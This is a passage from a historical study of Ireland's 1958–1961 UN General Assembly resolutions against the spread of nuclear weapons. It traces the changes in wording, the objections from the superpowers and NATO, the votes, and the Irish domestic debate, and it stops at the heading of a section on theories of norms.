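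Aiken was annoyed by the American objections and answered each of them. He said nobody could accuse him of equating the two superpowers, because he had denounced Soviet conduct in Hungary and had just done the same over Tibet. This didn't address the American concern that the two governments would not feel equally bound by a resolution. His answer about propaganda was better. He thought the Soviet Union needed no new openings for propaganda, because the West had already given it plenty and it could invent the rest. On verification, he said that no inspection system could be perfect and that governments should settle for a reasonable one. He found the American position far too rigid and thought both sides were using inspection as an excuse for not agreeing. When McLeod reminded him that the Senate had to approve any treaty, Aiken replied that the Senate's failure to ratify the Treaty of Versailles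 had set American foreign policy back at least twenty years.

His strongest reply rested on his conviction that Moscow would accept such an agreement and keep it, because it would give Moscow an excuse to refuse nuclear weapons to China, East Germany and Poland. If he was right, the lack of inspectors mattered less. He also expected Western European governments to welcome the agreement because he thought they still feared West Germany.

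The new reference to inspection did not satisfy the British. In a note attached to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1959), the Foreign Office called the draft unrealistic. It argued that to be sure nobody was passing weapons on, inspectors would have to count every warhead the nuclear powers owned and keep checking. If governments ever accepted that much control, the spread of nuclear weapons would no longer be a problem. The Foreign Office preferred a test ban. Ireland therefore had difficulty satisfying both governments, because the Americans could not accept a promise without inspection and the British thought the necessary inspection belonged at the very end of disarmament.

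Ireland, the only sponsor, avoided this problem by asking for less in the text that went to the vote in November. Resolution 1380 suggested that a new ten-nation disarmament committee, with five members from each bloc, consider how to avert the danger. In particular, the committee was to consider the feasibility of an agreement, subject to inspection and control, under which nuclear powers would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not manufacture them. The resolution invited the committee to report its results to the Disarmament Commission but did not commit any government to act.

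This helped in the First Committee's debate of 16 November, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959). Turkey's delegate said he could support the draft because it was purely procedural. Lodge said that sending the question to the ten-nation committee did not imply that governments could settle it separately from the rest of disarmament, which met Dulles's objection to isolated steps. It also helped that Aiken had reused the wording of the previous year's paragraph. The delegates of Venezuela and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) both recalled voting for that paragraph when they announced their support for the new draft.

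The Soviet bloc objected to the wording that had made the text easier for NATO to accept. Bulgaria's delegate complained that, under the draft, a nuclear power could still station its weapons on an ally's territory as long as it kept control of them. The Soviet delegate said that by ignoring this practice the draft gave it "tacit approval", and the Czechoslovak delegate accused NATO of forcing the weapons on its allies. As the State Department had predicted, the debate gave Moscow a platform. But the attack did Washington little harm, because the Soviet delegate was also explaining why he would not support a resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons, while Lodge was voting for it. Aiken had misjudged Moscow's attitude, at least for that year.

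Aiken did not win over the French either. Their delegate, Jules Moch, objected to a nuclear monopoly whose members could continue the arms race, and to "discriminatory methods" for halting one country's scientific development. Aiken may have meant to count France among the nuclear powers, but the resolution named no countries, and France had not yet tested a bomb.

The committee approved the draft by 66 votes to none, and on 20 November the full Assembly adopted it by 68 to none. The UN General Assembly's voting record lists twelve abstentions: the nine Soviet-bloc members, France, Peru and China, then represented by the government on Taiwan. Britain voted in favour but said little about what it had agreed to. In the House of Commons, Denis Healey of the Labour Party asked whether the vote meant the government would never support giving control of warheads to countries that had not made them.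 The foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, replied that an affirmative vote "implies support for the resolution" (Hansard, 1959).

### 1960: a call for restraint at once

The ten-nation committee did not produce an agreement. In June 1960 Aiken warned the Irish parliament that the outlook was uncertain. All a small country could do, he said in Dáil Éireann's *Vote 53—External Affairs* (1960), was "to keep trying and hope for the best". Later that month the Soviet bloc walked out of the committee, which ended the procedure that resolution 1380 had relied on. By then France had tested its first nuclear bomb.

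Ireland, now with co-sponsors, proposed a new text that did not depend on any committee. Resolution 1576 called on all governments to make every effort to reach a permanent agreement and, until they had one, to take "temporary and voluntary" measures. The nuclear powers were not to give other nations control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them. The other states were not to make nuclear weapons or try to acquire them. These measures were similar to the promises that Aiken had failed to get into the testing resolution two years earlier, but they also covered technical information.

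The Americans decided to abstain, and were disturbed that Britain and several other allies meant to vote in favour. In a November cable to its mission at NATO, the US State Department (1960) explained why the allies should reconsider. It conceded that a ban on relinquishing control was not strictly inconsistent with new ways of sharing nuclear weapons inside NATO, and British officials seemed to be relying on this point. But the State Department considered the distinction "artificial" and did not want to have to use it later to defend a bigger NATO stockpile. It also disliked even an implied moral commitment with no time limit. The resolution called its measures temporary, but they would last until governments reached a permanent agreement, and governments might never reach one.

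In the cable, the State Department still complained that nobody could check whether other states were complying, but called this "not major point". In July 1959 it had been perhaps the most important American objection. The comparison is not quite fair, because in 1960 Ireland was asking for voluntary restraint rather than a treaty, but it suggests that NATO had mattered more all along than the Americans could say in public. They also worried that accepting a declaration without controls might set a precedent for the rest of disarmament and would relieve the Soviet Union of pressure to accept a halt to nuclear production.

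Britain soon changed its mind. British officials told Washington that they would abstain, and said a major factor was their fear that a split vote would make the NATO powers look divided. Australia also planned to abstain and had urged Britain to do the same. In a second cable, the US State Department (1960) asked its UN mission to get the British to announce their decision more widely, since it might influence other votes.

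On 20 December 1960 the Assembly adopted resolution 1576 by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions. The vote still made the NATO allies look divided. According to the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960), ten NATO members abstained, including the United States, Britain and France, while Canada, Denmark, Norway and Iceland voted in favour.

The whole Soviet bloc also changed its vote. Its reasons are less clear than the American ones, because the phrase about control still left NATO's existing stockpiles alone. On 1 December, Bulgaria's delegate was still warning, in the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, that partial measures must not become a substitute for general disarmament. But the new text asked for immediate restraint and covered information as well as weapons. The United States would also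 not support it while NATO was considering closer nuclear sharing, and that alone may have made it attractive to the bloc.

### Why coming back each year worked

| | 1958 paragraph, First Committee | Resolution 1380, 1959 | Resolution 1576, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, against, abstaining | 37–0–44 | 68–0–12 | 68–0–26 |
| United States | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| Britain | Abstained | For | Abstained |
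| Soviet Union | For | Abstained | For |
| France | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

Resolution 1576 received 68 votes in 1960, as many as resolution 1380 had in 1959, but from a rather different set of countries. Twenty-two states that had voted for resolution 1380 abstained on resolution 1576, and 22 others replaced them: the nine from the Soviet bloc, twelve that had joined the UN that year, and Morocco, which had not voted in 1959.

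The proposal did persuade some states, though. Nineteen abstained on the 1958 paragraph and then voted for both resolutions. They included Canada, Japan and Israel, which could conceivably have built nuclear weapons, and Denmark and Norway, which belonged to NATO. Canada, Denmark and Norway voted in favor again in 1960 even though the United States wanted its allies to abstain. By then the nineteen governments had two more years to study the proposal, as Aiken had hoped when he withdrew his first draft, and the French test had made his warning harder to dismiss.

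Persistence did much less to move the superpowers, whose votes depended on the resolution's wording. A request for a study suited the United States and annoyed the Soviet Union, while a call for immediate restraint had the opposite effect. With the superpowers, reintroducing the proposal each year helped mainly by showing the Irish what to change. In 1958 the Americans objected to a new commission and to a promise without inspection, so the 1959 text referred the matter to an existing committee and mentioned inspection. The Irish also changed "supply" to "control" because NATO governments were worried about their stockpiles.

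It also helped that no government had ever voted against the proposal. Those that had abstained could support it later by saying that the text had improved, without having to reverse a no vote in public. I think the 1958 withdrawal was probably Aiken's best decision of the three years, even if he made it reluctantly, because a heavy Western vote against a mere study commission would have been very hard to undo by the following autumn.

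The Soviet delegate objected to small steps, reasonably arguing that a weak resolution could create "dangerous illusions" that governments were dealing with the problem. Resolution 1380 could easily have done that, since it referred the question to a committee that broke up within months. Because Ireland brought the subject back in 1960, governments could not treat it as settled. By the end of that year, the United States and the Soviet Union had each voted for a different version of the Irish proposal.

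## How the 1961 text was worded so that both superpowers could accept it

In August 1961 Ireland began looking for a text that both superpowers would vote for. In 1959 the Assembly had asked a committee to study an agreement, and in 1960 it had asked governments for voluntary restraint. Ireland now wanted the Assembly to go further and call for the agreement itself.

Aiken raised the idea with Grant Stockdale, the American ambassador in Dublin, and his department followed up with a preliminary draft. Aiken had apparently told Stockdale that Ireland was sounding out Moscow. But *Sixteenth Session Irish Item on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (Stockdale, 1961) reports that Seán Ronan, a senior official in the department, knew of no recent attempt to do so and thought the minister might have been "somewhat carried away by his own concern".

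Ireland then gave the draft to American, British, French, Canadian and Japanese diplomats in Dublin, and to the Soviet and Polish delegations in New York. Aiken sent Ronan to New York as a delegate to the First Committee. Ronan (1961) explained the changes in wording to his department in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the day after the Assembly adopted the resolution. The table compares the August draft with the final text, which the United Nations (1961) published as resolution 1665.

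| | August draft | Resolution 1665 | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear states would promise | Not to give nuclear weapons to others | Not to relinquish control of them | Britain and the United States |
| Other states would promise | Not to accept or make them | Not to make them or acquire control of them | Britain and most other NATO members |
| Who should secure the agreement | The four nuclear powers | All states, especially the nuclear ones | Britain |
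| Inspection | A duty in the agreement | In the preamble only | The Soviet Union |
| Manufacturing information | Not covered | Nuclear states would not pass it on | Ireland, following resolution 1576 |
| Resolution 1576 | Reaffirmed | Recalled in the preamble | Probably the United States, which had abstained on it |

### "Give" and "control"

British diplomats in Washington told the State Department that the August draft was much more dangerous than the previous year's resolution. It was also awkward to deal with because Soviet and French diplomats already had copies. According to a telegram from the US Department of State (1961) to its Dublin embassy, Britain objected mainly to the phrase "not to give", which it considered incompatible with NATO's existing arrangements. "Give" raised the same difficulty as "supply" had in 1958, since it could cover handing a warhead to allied troops in a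 war even if the United States still decided whether they used it.

Britain also disliked the mention of four nuclear powers because it might cause trouble with France. Britain suggested that Ireland reuse a paragraph from the preamble of resolution 1576 or, better still, simply support a new American disarmament declaration.

The State Department did not object to the reference to four powers. It would accept the Irish draft if "not to relinquish control over" replaced "not to give" and if Britain and France also supported it. Ireland could make this change without much embarrassment, since the preamble of its August draft already referred to relinquishing control. Britain also got most of what it wanted. The final text does not state the number of nuclear powers, and its preamble repeats the 1960 paragraph almost word for word.

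### What changed in Washington

In November 1960 the Eisenhower administration called the distinction between sharing weapons and giving up control of them "artificial", and abstained. The Kennedy administration, which took office in January 1961, made that distinction its condition for voting yes.

The new administration had addressed the spread of nuclear weapons in its own disarmament plan. That autumn the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a disarmament declaration to the Assembly. According to Ronan, both declarations mentioned steps against proliferation that could be taken before any agreement on general and complete disarmament, and this improved Ireland's chances of getting a stronger text. In 1958 Dulles had objected to a ban on transfers because it would be an isolated step. The British also noticed that the American declaration used language very close to that of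 resolution 1576. The United States would have found it hard to explain another abstention after proposing nearly the same rule itself.

American plans for NATO had changed much less. The Kennedy administration meant to keep the stockpiles in Europe and leave room for a multilateral force, in which several allies would operate nuclear weapons together. It argued that the Irish wording applied to national forces, not multinational ones. Kennedy's officials, unlike Eisenhower's, were willing to rely on this kind of reading.

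The Irish resolution does not seem to have been a high priority in Washington. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* deals mainly with the test ban and mentions the Irish text in brackets among "other minor resolutions". Still, American diplomats spent much of October trying to persuade their allies to support it.

### The argument inside NATO

On 11 October 1961 the American representative told the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, that the United States would vote for the Irish text if Ireland accepted the proposed amendments. He asked the other members to support it too, and Britain indicated that it would. But according to the American mission's telegram about the meeting (US Department of State, 1961), there was "deep concern" from Belgium, the Netherlands and Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general. They saw a basic contradiction between the commitment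 in the resolution and the development of NATO's nuclear strength.

The Belgian representative, André de Staercke, pointed out that the commitment affected the non-nuclear allies as well as the United States. They would be promising not to accept nuclear weapons, which he thought would conflict with several current NATO programmes. Changing "give" to "relinquish control" had solved the problem only for suppliers, because recipients would still have to promise not to "accept" the weapons at all.

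The American representative replied that the wording did not apply to a multinational force, and asked what the allies thought of saying so publicly during the Assembly debate. The Dutch representative answered that only the commitment would count at the UN, whatever the Americans said about it. After the meeting another participant warned that the Soviet Union would probably stretch the wording to cover missiles and aircraft as well as warheads. The American mission in Paris advised Washington not to commit itself yet.

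American diplomats in New York disliked the idea of a public statement for different reasons. On 20 October they warned the State Department that a statement could lead to accusations of a "disingenuous attempt to mislead world" opinion about the American disarmament plan, and could bring NATO's nuclear sharing before the Assembly. They thought the wording was clear enough and hoped to avoid the discussion.

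Canadian diplomats agreed and gave the Americans a new draft. In the version then under discussion, the non-nuclear states' promise was in a separate paragraph. Canada feared this would suggest that states could act outside an international agreement, and therefore outside disarmament. Its draft put both promises in one agreement, as Ireland's original draft had done, and the final text does the same.

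When the Council met again on 25 October, the Americans proposed that it adopt an internal resolution stating that the Irish text was consistent with the existing stockpiles and with any future multilateral force. Members could publish this view if they needed to. The State Department received a discouraging report of the discussion. Belgium's representative called the American argument admirably subtle but not good, and expected serious difficulties in the Belgian parliament. The Dutch representative reminded the Americans that they themselves had warned against implied moral commitments in 1960. He said NATO governments might argue their way out of such a commitment to their own satisfaction, but not to that of others. Stikker called accepting the ambiguity the "worst of all policies".

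Denmark, Norway and Canada were willing to support the resolution as it stood. Despite American efforts to persuade them, every non-nuclear ally whose forces could deliver nuclear weapons refused, and these allies mattered most to the sharing arrangements.

Britain proposed inserting "control of" after "accept", so that non-nuclear states would promise only not to accept control of nuclear weapons. The British representative said this would separate stationing the weapons on an ally's territory from the "button pressing" procedure. Stikker would have preferred "full national control", which would have made it much easier to argue that a jointly run force was allowed. The British thought this went too far and that the Irish would resist it. Most of the allies reluctantly accepted the British amendment. France and Portugal intended to abstain whatever the text said, and the US delegation reserved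 its position until it had consulted Washington.

Agreement on the wording nearly broke down again in November. The US Mission to the United Nations (1961) reported that Ronan told an American delegate, "rather hesitantly", that "possession" had replaced "control" at one point in the draft. The American replied that this would cause difficulties, presumably because allied troops might hold a warhead that the United States still controlled. The final text uses "control" in both promises. Non-nuclear states would undertake not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire control of such weapons", so a country could host American warheads without breaking the rule.

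These changes won over most of the allies who had objected in October. The Netherlands spoke in favour of the resolution in the First Committee, and Italy said it preferred the Irish approach to the Swedish one. Neither government had to accept the American interpretation, because both could rely on the wording instead.

### Inspection, information and the missing forum

The August draft would have required the parties to help with any inspection needed to check that each was keeping its promises. But the nuclear powers could not agree on what the inspection should be, and Ronan told the Americans that this would prevent any action. In mid-November the Irish were redrafting the clause to cover only the non-nuclear states. The bargain was already unequal, and this change would have made it more so, because only the countries giving up nuclear weapons would have been inspected.

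The Irish moved the mention of inspection to the preamble, which Ronan says they did in deference to the Soviet Union. The preamble of a UN resolution gives the Assembly's reasons, while the numbered operative paragraphs contain its requests. The preamble of resolution 1665 expresses the Assembly's belief in an agreement "subject to inspection and control", but the operative paragraph asking states to conclude one does not mention inspection. The Soviet Union had already voted for nearly the same preamble in 1960.

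This was a considerable concession by the United States, which had refused in 1959 to accept any obligation without verification. But it was fairly safe, because the resolution created no obligation to verify and American negotiators could still demand inspectors when a treaty was written. The new wording let the superpowers put off settling their disagreement about inspection.

Ireland left the ban on passing on manufacturing information out of the draft it circulated on 17 November and restored it on 29 November, a day before the committee's decision. Ronan explains only that the idea was in the previous year's resolution and that it seemed best to keep it. The United States had little reason to object, because the State Department had said in its 1960 instructions that the country did not pass on information that might help others make nuclear weapons, unless they already had a substantial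 capability. The addition covered the kind of help that Aiken's 1958 amendments had left out. Nuclear states would promise not to transmit the information, but other states would not have to promise not to seek it.

Ireland also considered naming a forum where governments should negotiate the agreement, but left it out after consulting other delegations. Resolution 1380 had sent the question to a committee that collapsed within months, and in November 1961 the superpowers were still arguing about who should sit on its replacement. On 28 November the Assembly urged them to settle this. The alternative was the UN Disarmament Commission, which included every member state, but the major powers considered it extraneous.

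Aiken suggested a procedure in his speech rather than in the resolution. A small committee of experts from the nuclear powers could draft the agreement. Those powers would sign it first, then submit it to the UN for approval and open it to all other states. This fits the Wilson Center's account, which says Aiken thought the leading nuclear states had the power to construct a global agreement and a common interest in doing so. Leaving the procedure out of the resolution removed a possible source of disagreement, but it also meant that no particular body had to take up the question. The resolution also set no deadline.

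### The Swedish alternative

On 17 November, the day Ireland circulated its draft, Sweden's foreign minister, Östen Undén, proposed a different approach. The UN's *First Committee, 1196th Meeting* (1961) lists Austria, Ceylon, Ethiopia, Libya and Sudan as Sweden's co-sponsors; Cambodia and Tunisia joined later. They wanted the Secretary-General to ask on what conditions non-nuclear states might promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to let any other country keep such weapons on their territory in future.

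The Swedish draft was in one sense milder than the Irish one, because it asked for an inquiry rather than a treaty, but it met much more opposition. The committee approved it by 57 votes to 12, with 32 abstentions. The votes against came from Spain, Nicaragua and the ten NATO members that had abstained on resolution 1576, including the United States, Britain and France. Four other NATO members, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Iceland, again voted in favour.

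Edward Heath, who spoke for the British government on foreign affairs in the House of Commons, objected that refusing another country's weapons was contrary to NATO's basic strategy of keeping American warheads in Europe (Hansard, 1961). The United States argued in committee that governments would first have to remove the conditions that made such defences necessary.

The sponsors of the Swedish draft had asked Ireland to join them. Ireland agreed to vote for it but not to co-sponsor it, because it felt it could not ask non-nuclear countries to refuse help from nuclear-armed allies whose weapons they might want on their soil. Ireland probably had a tactical reason too. According to an editor's note to Ronan's report, the Irish expected NATO to resist the Swedish draft as it had resisted their own earlier ones. Ronan had spent weeks assuring NATO delegations that the Irish text would not threaten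 their defences, and they would have had good reason to doubt him if Ireland had co-sponsored the Swedish draft.

The full Assembly adopted the Swedish draft on 4 December as resolution 1664, by 58 votes to 10 with 23 abstentions. The resolution led to an inquiry in which the Secretary-General wrote to governments in January and Australia, for example, answered in March, according to a collection of replies published by the United Nations (1962).

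The two drafts come close to a natural experiment, since the same governments considered them in the same weeks. The comparison isn't perfect, because many delegations also disliked the Swedish draft for putting all the emphasis on the non-nuclear states. Even so, it strongly suggests that Ireland would have lost American and British support if it had tried to restrict the stationing of nuclear weapons abroad. The Swedish draft may have helped Ireland by giving NATO governments a text they liked less to compare with the Irish one.

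### Adoption without a vote

By the end of November, France was the only obstacle to unanimity. French diplomats had told Ronan that they admired the Irish initiative but would have to abstain if the committee voted on the resolution.

The Irish suggested that adoption by acclamation might make France's position easier, since it would not have to abstain. The French agreed "with some reluctance". Víctor Andrés Belaúnde of Peru, a former president of the Assembly, then proposed, by arrangement with the Irish, that the committee approve the draft unanimously without a vote. Nobody objected, and on 30 November the chairman declared the draft adopted.

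France gave up very little by agreeing. It avoided being the only government, or one of very few, to withhold support from a popular cause, and it did not have to say it had changed its mind. Ireland could say that no government had opposed the resolution or abstained on it.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution in the same way on 4 December. The record of the United Nations' *1070th Plenary Meeting* (1961) is almost entirely about whether the People's Republic of China should have China's seat. Just before the meeting closed at 5.05 p.m., the president turned to the Irish resolution. He said that since the committee had been unanimous, he would assume the Assembly was too unless someone objected, and nobody did. Heath later told the Commons that the British delegate had "voted for the resolution on both occasions", but neither the committee nor the Assembly had held a vote.

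Noel Dorr, the most junior member of the Irish delegation in 1961, stresses in The Irish Times that the Assembly was unanimous and did not merely reach a consensus, which he calls the best possible outcome. It was certainly the best result available to Ireland, but Ronan's account shows that the unanimity resulted partly from the procedure. France kept quiet about its reservations, while several other governments explained theirs in the debate.

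### What the wording left open

The foreign minister of Ukraine, which had its own seat at the UN, spoke for the Soviet bloc in the committee. He praised the Irish initiative and supported the draft, but complained that it did not mention moving nuclear weapons to other countries' territory, which he considered no different from relinquishing control of them. He also attacked West Germany, whose troops were training to use the weapons. Poland's delegate warned that if West Germany got nuclear weapons, other countries might feel threatened and arm themselves in a "chain reaction". The American delegate replied that NATO stockpiled the weapons only for deterrence.

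The Soviet bloc and the United States therefore endorsed the same sentence but disagreed about whether NATO was already violating it. The Americans had the better reading on the existing stockpiles, because the warheads were still in American custody. The Soviet side partly conceded this by complaining about what the text left out.

A multilateral force was a harder case. The United States might, for example, give warheads to a fleet run jointly by several allies, who would decide together when to fire. The resolution referred to relinquishing control to "States not possessing such weapons". The Americans could say that a joint fleet was not a state, while the Soviet Union could answer that West Germany was one and would now share control. The Irish had left the wording open to both readings on the point that worried Moscow most.

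India's delegate raised a different problem, in what Ronan called the most critical and "perhaps condescending" speech of the debate. He reminded the committee that India had brought up the spread of nuclear weapons in 1956, and said the Irish text did not go far enough. He had heard that the agreement could come only as part of general and complete disarmament. If so, he said, the resolution would have very little effect, and some countries might build nuclear weapons during the long wait. The superpowers' declarations partly addressed his concern, since both allowed for earlier steps. But Canada had assumed in October that the agreement would be part of disarmament, and Ronan reported that the major powers wanted to discuss it in that context.

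India also wanted the text to say "transfer of control" instead of "relinquishing control". Ronan does not record the reason, but India may have worried that a nuclear power could share control with an ally without relinquishing its own. If so, the change would have reopened the argument that Britain and the United States had just settled with their allies. By then Aiken was unwilling to change the draft. When El Salvador suggested adding "or acquiring them" to the preamble to match the operative paragraph, he said he would have liked to agree but preferred not to alter a text that other delegations had already seen.

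The resolution was so vague that governments could not tell from it whether a NATO nuclear force was allowed. Stikker, on the Western side, had objected to the vagueness for this reason, as had the Soviet bloc. But a clear answer either way would probably have lost the support of one superpower, and Ireland had no means of winning it back. Ireland got both superpowers' public support for a treaty on this one subject, which neither of its earlier resolutions had achieved.

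The Assembly's unanimous vote also did not include Beijing, because the government on Taiwan still held China's seat. In the plenary debate on 4 December, shortly before the vote on the Irish resolution, one delegate warned that China could build the bomb even without outside help. If the Assembly kept Beijing out, he said, China might become the only nuclear power outside the United Nations.

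## Why a small state without nuclear weapons led

Ireland was the only sponsor of the 1959 and 1961 resolutions, and the four countries that joined it in 1960 co-sponsored a text Irish diplomats had already written. Ireland's success came partly from its history and its position outside the alliances, which other countries cannot copy. The rest came from several years of work by a handful of people, which another government could repeat.

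### Outside NATO but friendly to the West

Irish neutrality was fairly new, and Ireland still favoured the West. The government declared neutrality in 1939, a year after Britain gave up three strategic ports on Irish territory. In 1949 the United States invited Ireland to join NATO. Seán MacBride, then minister for external affairs, wanted American help in ending the partition of Ireland in return, but Washington would not give it. O'Driscoll's chapter *Ireland* (2023) describes how MacBride, and then Aiken in 1952, looked instead for a defence pact with the United States alone, which the Americans refused. As late as July 1956, a speaker told the Dáil that no Irish government could consider a military alliance while partition lasted (Oireachtas, 1956).

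In private, Ireland was closer to the West than this suggests. It had a covert intelligence relationship with Britain's MI5 after the war, and regular contact with the CIA from 1954. Its army had no more than 10,000 poorly equipped regulars, so in practice it relied on good relations with Britain and NATO.

Staying out of NATO probably mattered more to the campaign than neutrality as such, because it spared Ireland the pressure on allies to vote with the United States. In 1958 some delegations from NATO and its Southeast Asian counterpart hinted privately that they agreed with Aiken's aims, but they would not vote for or co-sponsor a resolution that the United States opposed. Britain faced the same pressure in 1960. British officials advised on the wording of resolution 1576 and put the Irish case to Washington, and the Irish changed "handing over" to "relinquish" to help them. Two weeks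 later the British ambassador in Dublin apologised that his government could not vote for the text after all, because it would find itself "out on a limb".

Ireland's history also appealed to newly independent countries. It had won independence from Britain in 1922, and Aiken had been a republican revolutionary. In 1958 nearly all the African and Asian members voted for his paragraph, except a few with close Western ties, such as Japan and the Philippines. But the importance of this history is easy to overstate, because Sweden had no such history and its 1961 draft still got 58 votes in the Assembly, despite opposition from most of NATO.

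The communist governments knew Ireland was anti-communist, but some liked its independence. In December 1957 a Polish diplomat told an Irish source that Ireland was "in an enviable position" because it could take a straight line at the UN. Poland voted first among the communist states in the 1958 roll call. Irish officials thought the other communist delegations, which had not had time to agree on a position, copied its vote. If so, some of Ireland's early support was luck. Soviet goodwill also had limits. When the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, and India's representative suggested that Ireland might chair the Disarmament Commission, Moscow objected because Ireland had no diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union.

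Ireland also had no nuclear weapons or nuclear industry to protect, so nobody could accuse it of defending a commercial lead or holding back a rival. Duffy, in *Ireland and nuclear power*, thinks neutrality is probably what allowed Ireland to play an important part in the negotiations, but the lack of an industry must have helped. Ireland did have its own interest in the outcome. O'Driscoll argues that the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile had ended any hope that neutrality would keep the country safe in the next war.

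### The minister and his diplomats

Ireland's circumstances were much the same before Aiken took office, but it made no proposal like his. A coalition led by Fine Gael, later the main opposition party, ran foreign policy from Ireland's admission to the UN until March 1957. In January of that year, Frederick Boland advised his minister to stay out of general disarmament debates because they were complicated and contentious. Austria and Finland were also neutral and had joined the UN on the same day as Ireland, but neither led efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

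The idea was Aiken's own. O'Driscoll found no record of exactly where he got it, but on 5 September 1958 Con Cremin, the head of Aiken's department, noted that Aiken had been "working very hard" for some days on a speech about it. Aiken then spent many weeks in New York during every session, which was remarkable for a foreign minister.

In Dublin, Aiken relied on the department's new UN section, led by Conor Cruise O'Brien, later well known as a writer and politician. O'Brien and his younger colleagues wanted Ireland to be an independent voice at the UN, like Sweden. Boland and Éamon Kennedy, the counsellor at the mission in New York, leaned more towards the West. Aiken generally sided with O'Brien on policy, but he needed Boland's contacts. Boland sounded out Barco in June 1959 and cultivated officials in the UN Secretariat. A delegation made up only of diplomats like Boland would probably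 not have attempted the initiative, but one without them might have misjudged the Americans even more badly than Aiken did in 1958.

The team also looked for support outside the UN. In February 1959 Aiken told O'Brien to interest British newspapers in the proposal, and on 7 May the *Manchester Guardian* published a well-informed article supporting it. In Washington, Irish diplomats approached George Kennan, the architect of America's early Cold War strategy, who praised Aiken's "valiant effort".

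All this took few people and no nuclear expertise, but it had limits. After the Assembly adopted resolution 1576, Aiken wanted the five sponsors to persuade other governments to declare, voluntarily and simultaneously, that they would follow it. His partners were slow and unenthusiastic, and Japan politely refused. Hautecouverture notes that Japan, Mexico and Morocco had not spoken in support of the text in the 1960 debate. In 1962 the United States was keen for Ireland to join the new disarmament committee in Geneva, but Aiken declined. His department was short of money and staff and had no disarmament section, so it could not have kept up with long technical negotiations.

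### The argument at home

Aiken's critics at home attacked the nuclear proposal as one of several ways he was offending Ireland's friends. They were angriest about his votes to let the Assembly discuss whether Communist China should hold China's seat. In November 1957 two Fine Gael deputies moved that the Dáil disapprove of his conduct at the UN. Aiken replied that he saw no reason to regret any of his statements or votes (Oireachtas, 1957). Cardinal D'Alton, Ireland's senior Catholic churchman, called his performance "truly lamentable".

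James Dillon of Fine Gael made the most serious case against the nuclear proposal on 2 July 1959, in a debate recorded in the Oireachtas' *Committee on Finance* (1959). He thought the only test of Irish diplomacy was whether it served a vital Irish interest. He argued that if a friend's vital interest was at stake and Ireland's was not, Ireland should support the friend and could expect the same in return. France badly wanted recognition as a nuclear power, and a French officer had just visited Dublin in a gesture of goodwill to present the flags of the Irish Brigade, the exiles who once fought for the French kings. Dillon called Aiken's work at the UN "childish meddling" and said Ireland was "slapping General de Gaulle across the face" by trying to keep France out of the nuclear club.

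Dillon was wrong about France, because Aiken had always meant to count it as a nuclear power. Dillon's general rule is sensible for most of a small country's business, since small countries need their friends, but it would let a friendly great power keep any subject off the agenda by calling it vital. Lionel Booth, from Aiken's own party, objected to the rule itself. In the Oireachtas debate of 7 July, he called short-term self-interest "a rotten basis for any policy" and said Ireland's vital interest, like every other country's, was to reduce tension and, if possible, secure peace.

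Other critics, as the Wilson Center summarises them, thought that "a tiny country" with limited interests and no nuclear industry should leave such matters to the great powers. Frank Sherwin, an independent deputy, told the Dáil to "leave moralising to others". Not all of Aiken's own party supported him either. Gerald Boland, a former Fianna Fáil minister, said that Ireland's safety depended on a strong United States and that he had never been neutral himself.

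Much therefore depended on Seán Lemass, who had replaced de Valera as Taoiseach (prime minister) in June. According to Oireachtas (1959), one deputy had already urged him to make Aiken give up his "middle of the road policy". Lemass instead defended Aiken on 7 July. Dáil Éireann (1959) records him saying that the government had discussed and approved Aiken's positions in advance, and that none was purely his own. He said that small countries had to support the rule of law between nations, and that he could not accept that the Assembly should avoid a subject "merely because one or other of the Great Powers did not wish it". He added that Ireland should take care over its timing and not ignore the interests of friendly states.

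This came at a useful moment, two weeks after Boland's talk with Barco and a month before Aiken gave the American ambassador his revised draft. American officials could no longer hope that a new Taoiseach would restrain his minister. Dillon had also warned that Ireland would get a reputation as a friend "on whom nobody can depend", but this did not happen. In September 1960 the Assembly elected Frederick Boland its president, with support from the United States, most of Western Europe and many Latin American, African and Asian states.

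### Who else might have led

Sweden was the obvious alternative, and O'Brien's section took it as a model, but in 1958 it was considering a bomb of its own. Thomas Jonter (2023), in *Sweden*, describes plans for 100 tactical weapons and a 1955 finding by the country's defence research agency that Sweden could build a bomb once it had plutonium. Military leaders and the Conservatives wanted the bomb, while Undén, the foreign minister, opposed it. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, was trying to put off the decision to avoid splitting his party. If Undén had asked other countries to renounce nuclear weapons, he would have made the choice that Erlander was postponing. By 1961 Erlander had come to support disarmament, and Undén could put forward his own plan at the UN.

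Sweden's option to build nuclear weapons was useful because it let Sweden make a threat that Ireland could not. In 1962 Swedish ministers said publicly that Sweden might become a nuclear state if the superpowers failed to agree on a test ban.

Canada would have set a better example than Ireland, because it could have built a bomb within a year and chose not to. But NATO held it back. In 1959, Canadian officials told the Irish that access to NATO's nuclear weapons on Canadian territory was not negotiable. Canada, Norway and Australia offered only "limited and discreet help", although Canada later supported all three resolutions.

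Poland had a strong motive because it feared a West German bomb, but no Western government would have trusted a Polish text. Aiken encountered this distrust in 1957, when he proposed that both sides gradually withdraw their troops from Central Europe. Western governments disliked his proposal partly because it resembled Poland's Rapacki Plan, even though Aiken's came first. Two years later, Dillon was still using the resemblance against him in the Dáil.

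India had raised the subject before Ireland and had far more influence among the new states, but it did not want to treat the spread of nuclear weapons separately from existing arsenals. In 1959 it criticised the Irish draft for not limiting the nuclear powers' own weapons production. India would probably have asked for such a limit in a resolution of its own, and the nuclear powers would have refused. India also had more to lose than Ireland by renouncing the bomb, because China might build one.

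### What theories of norms predict

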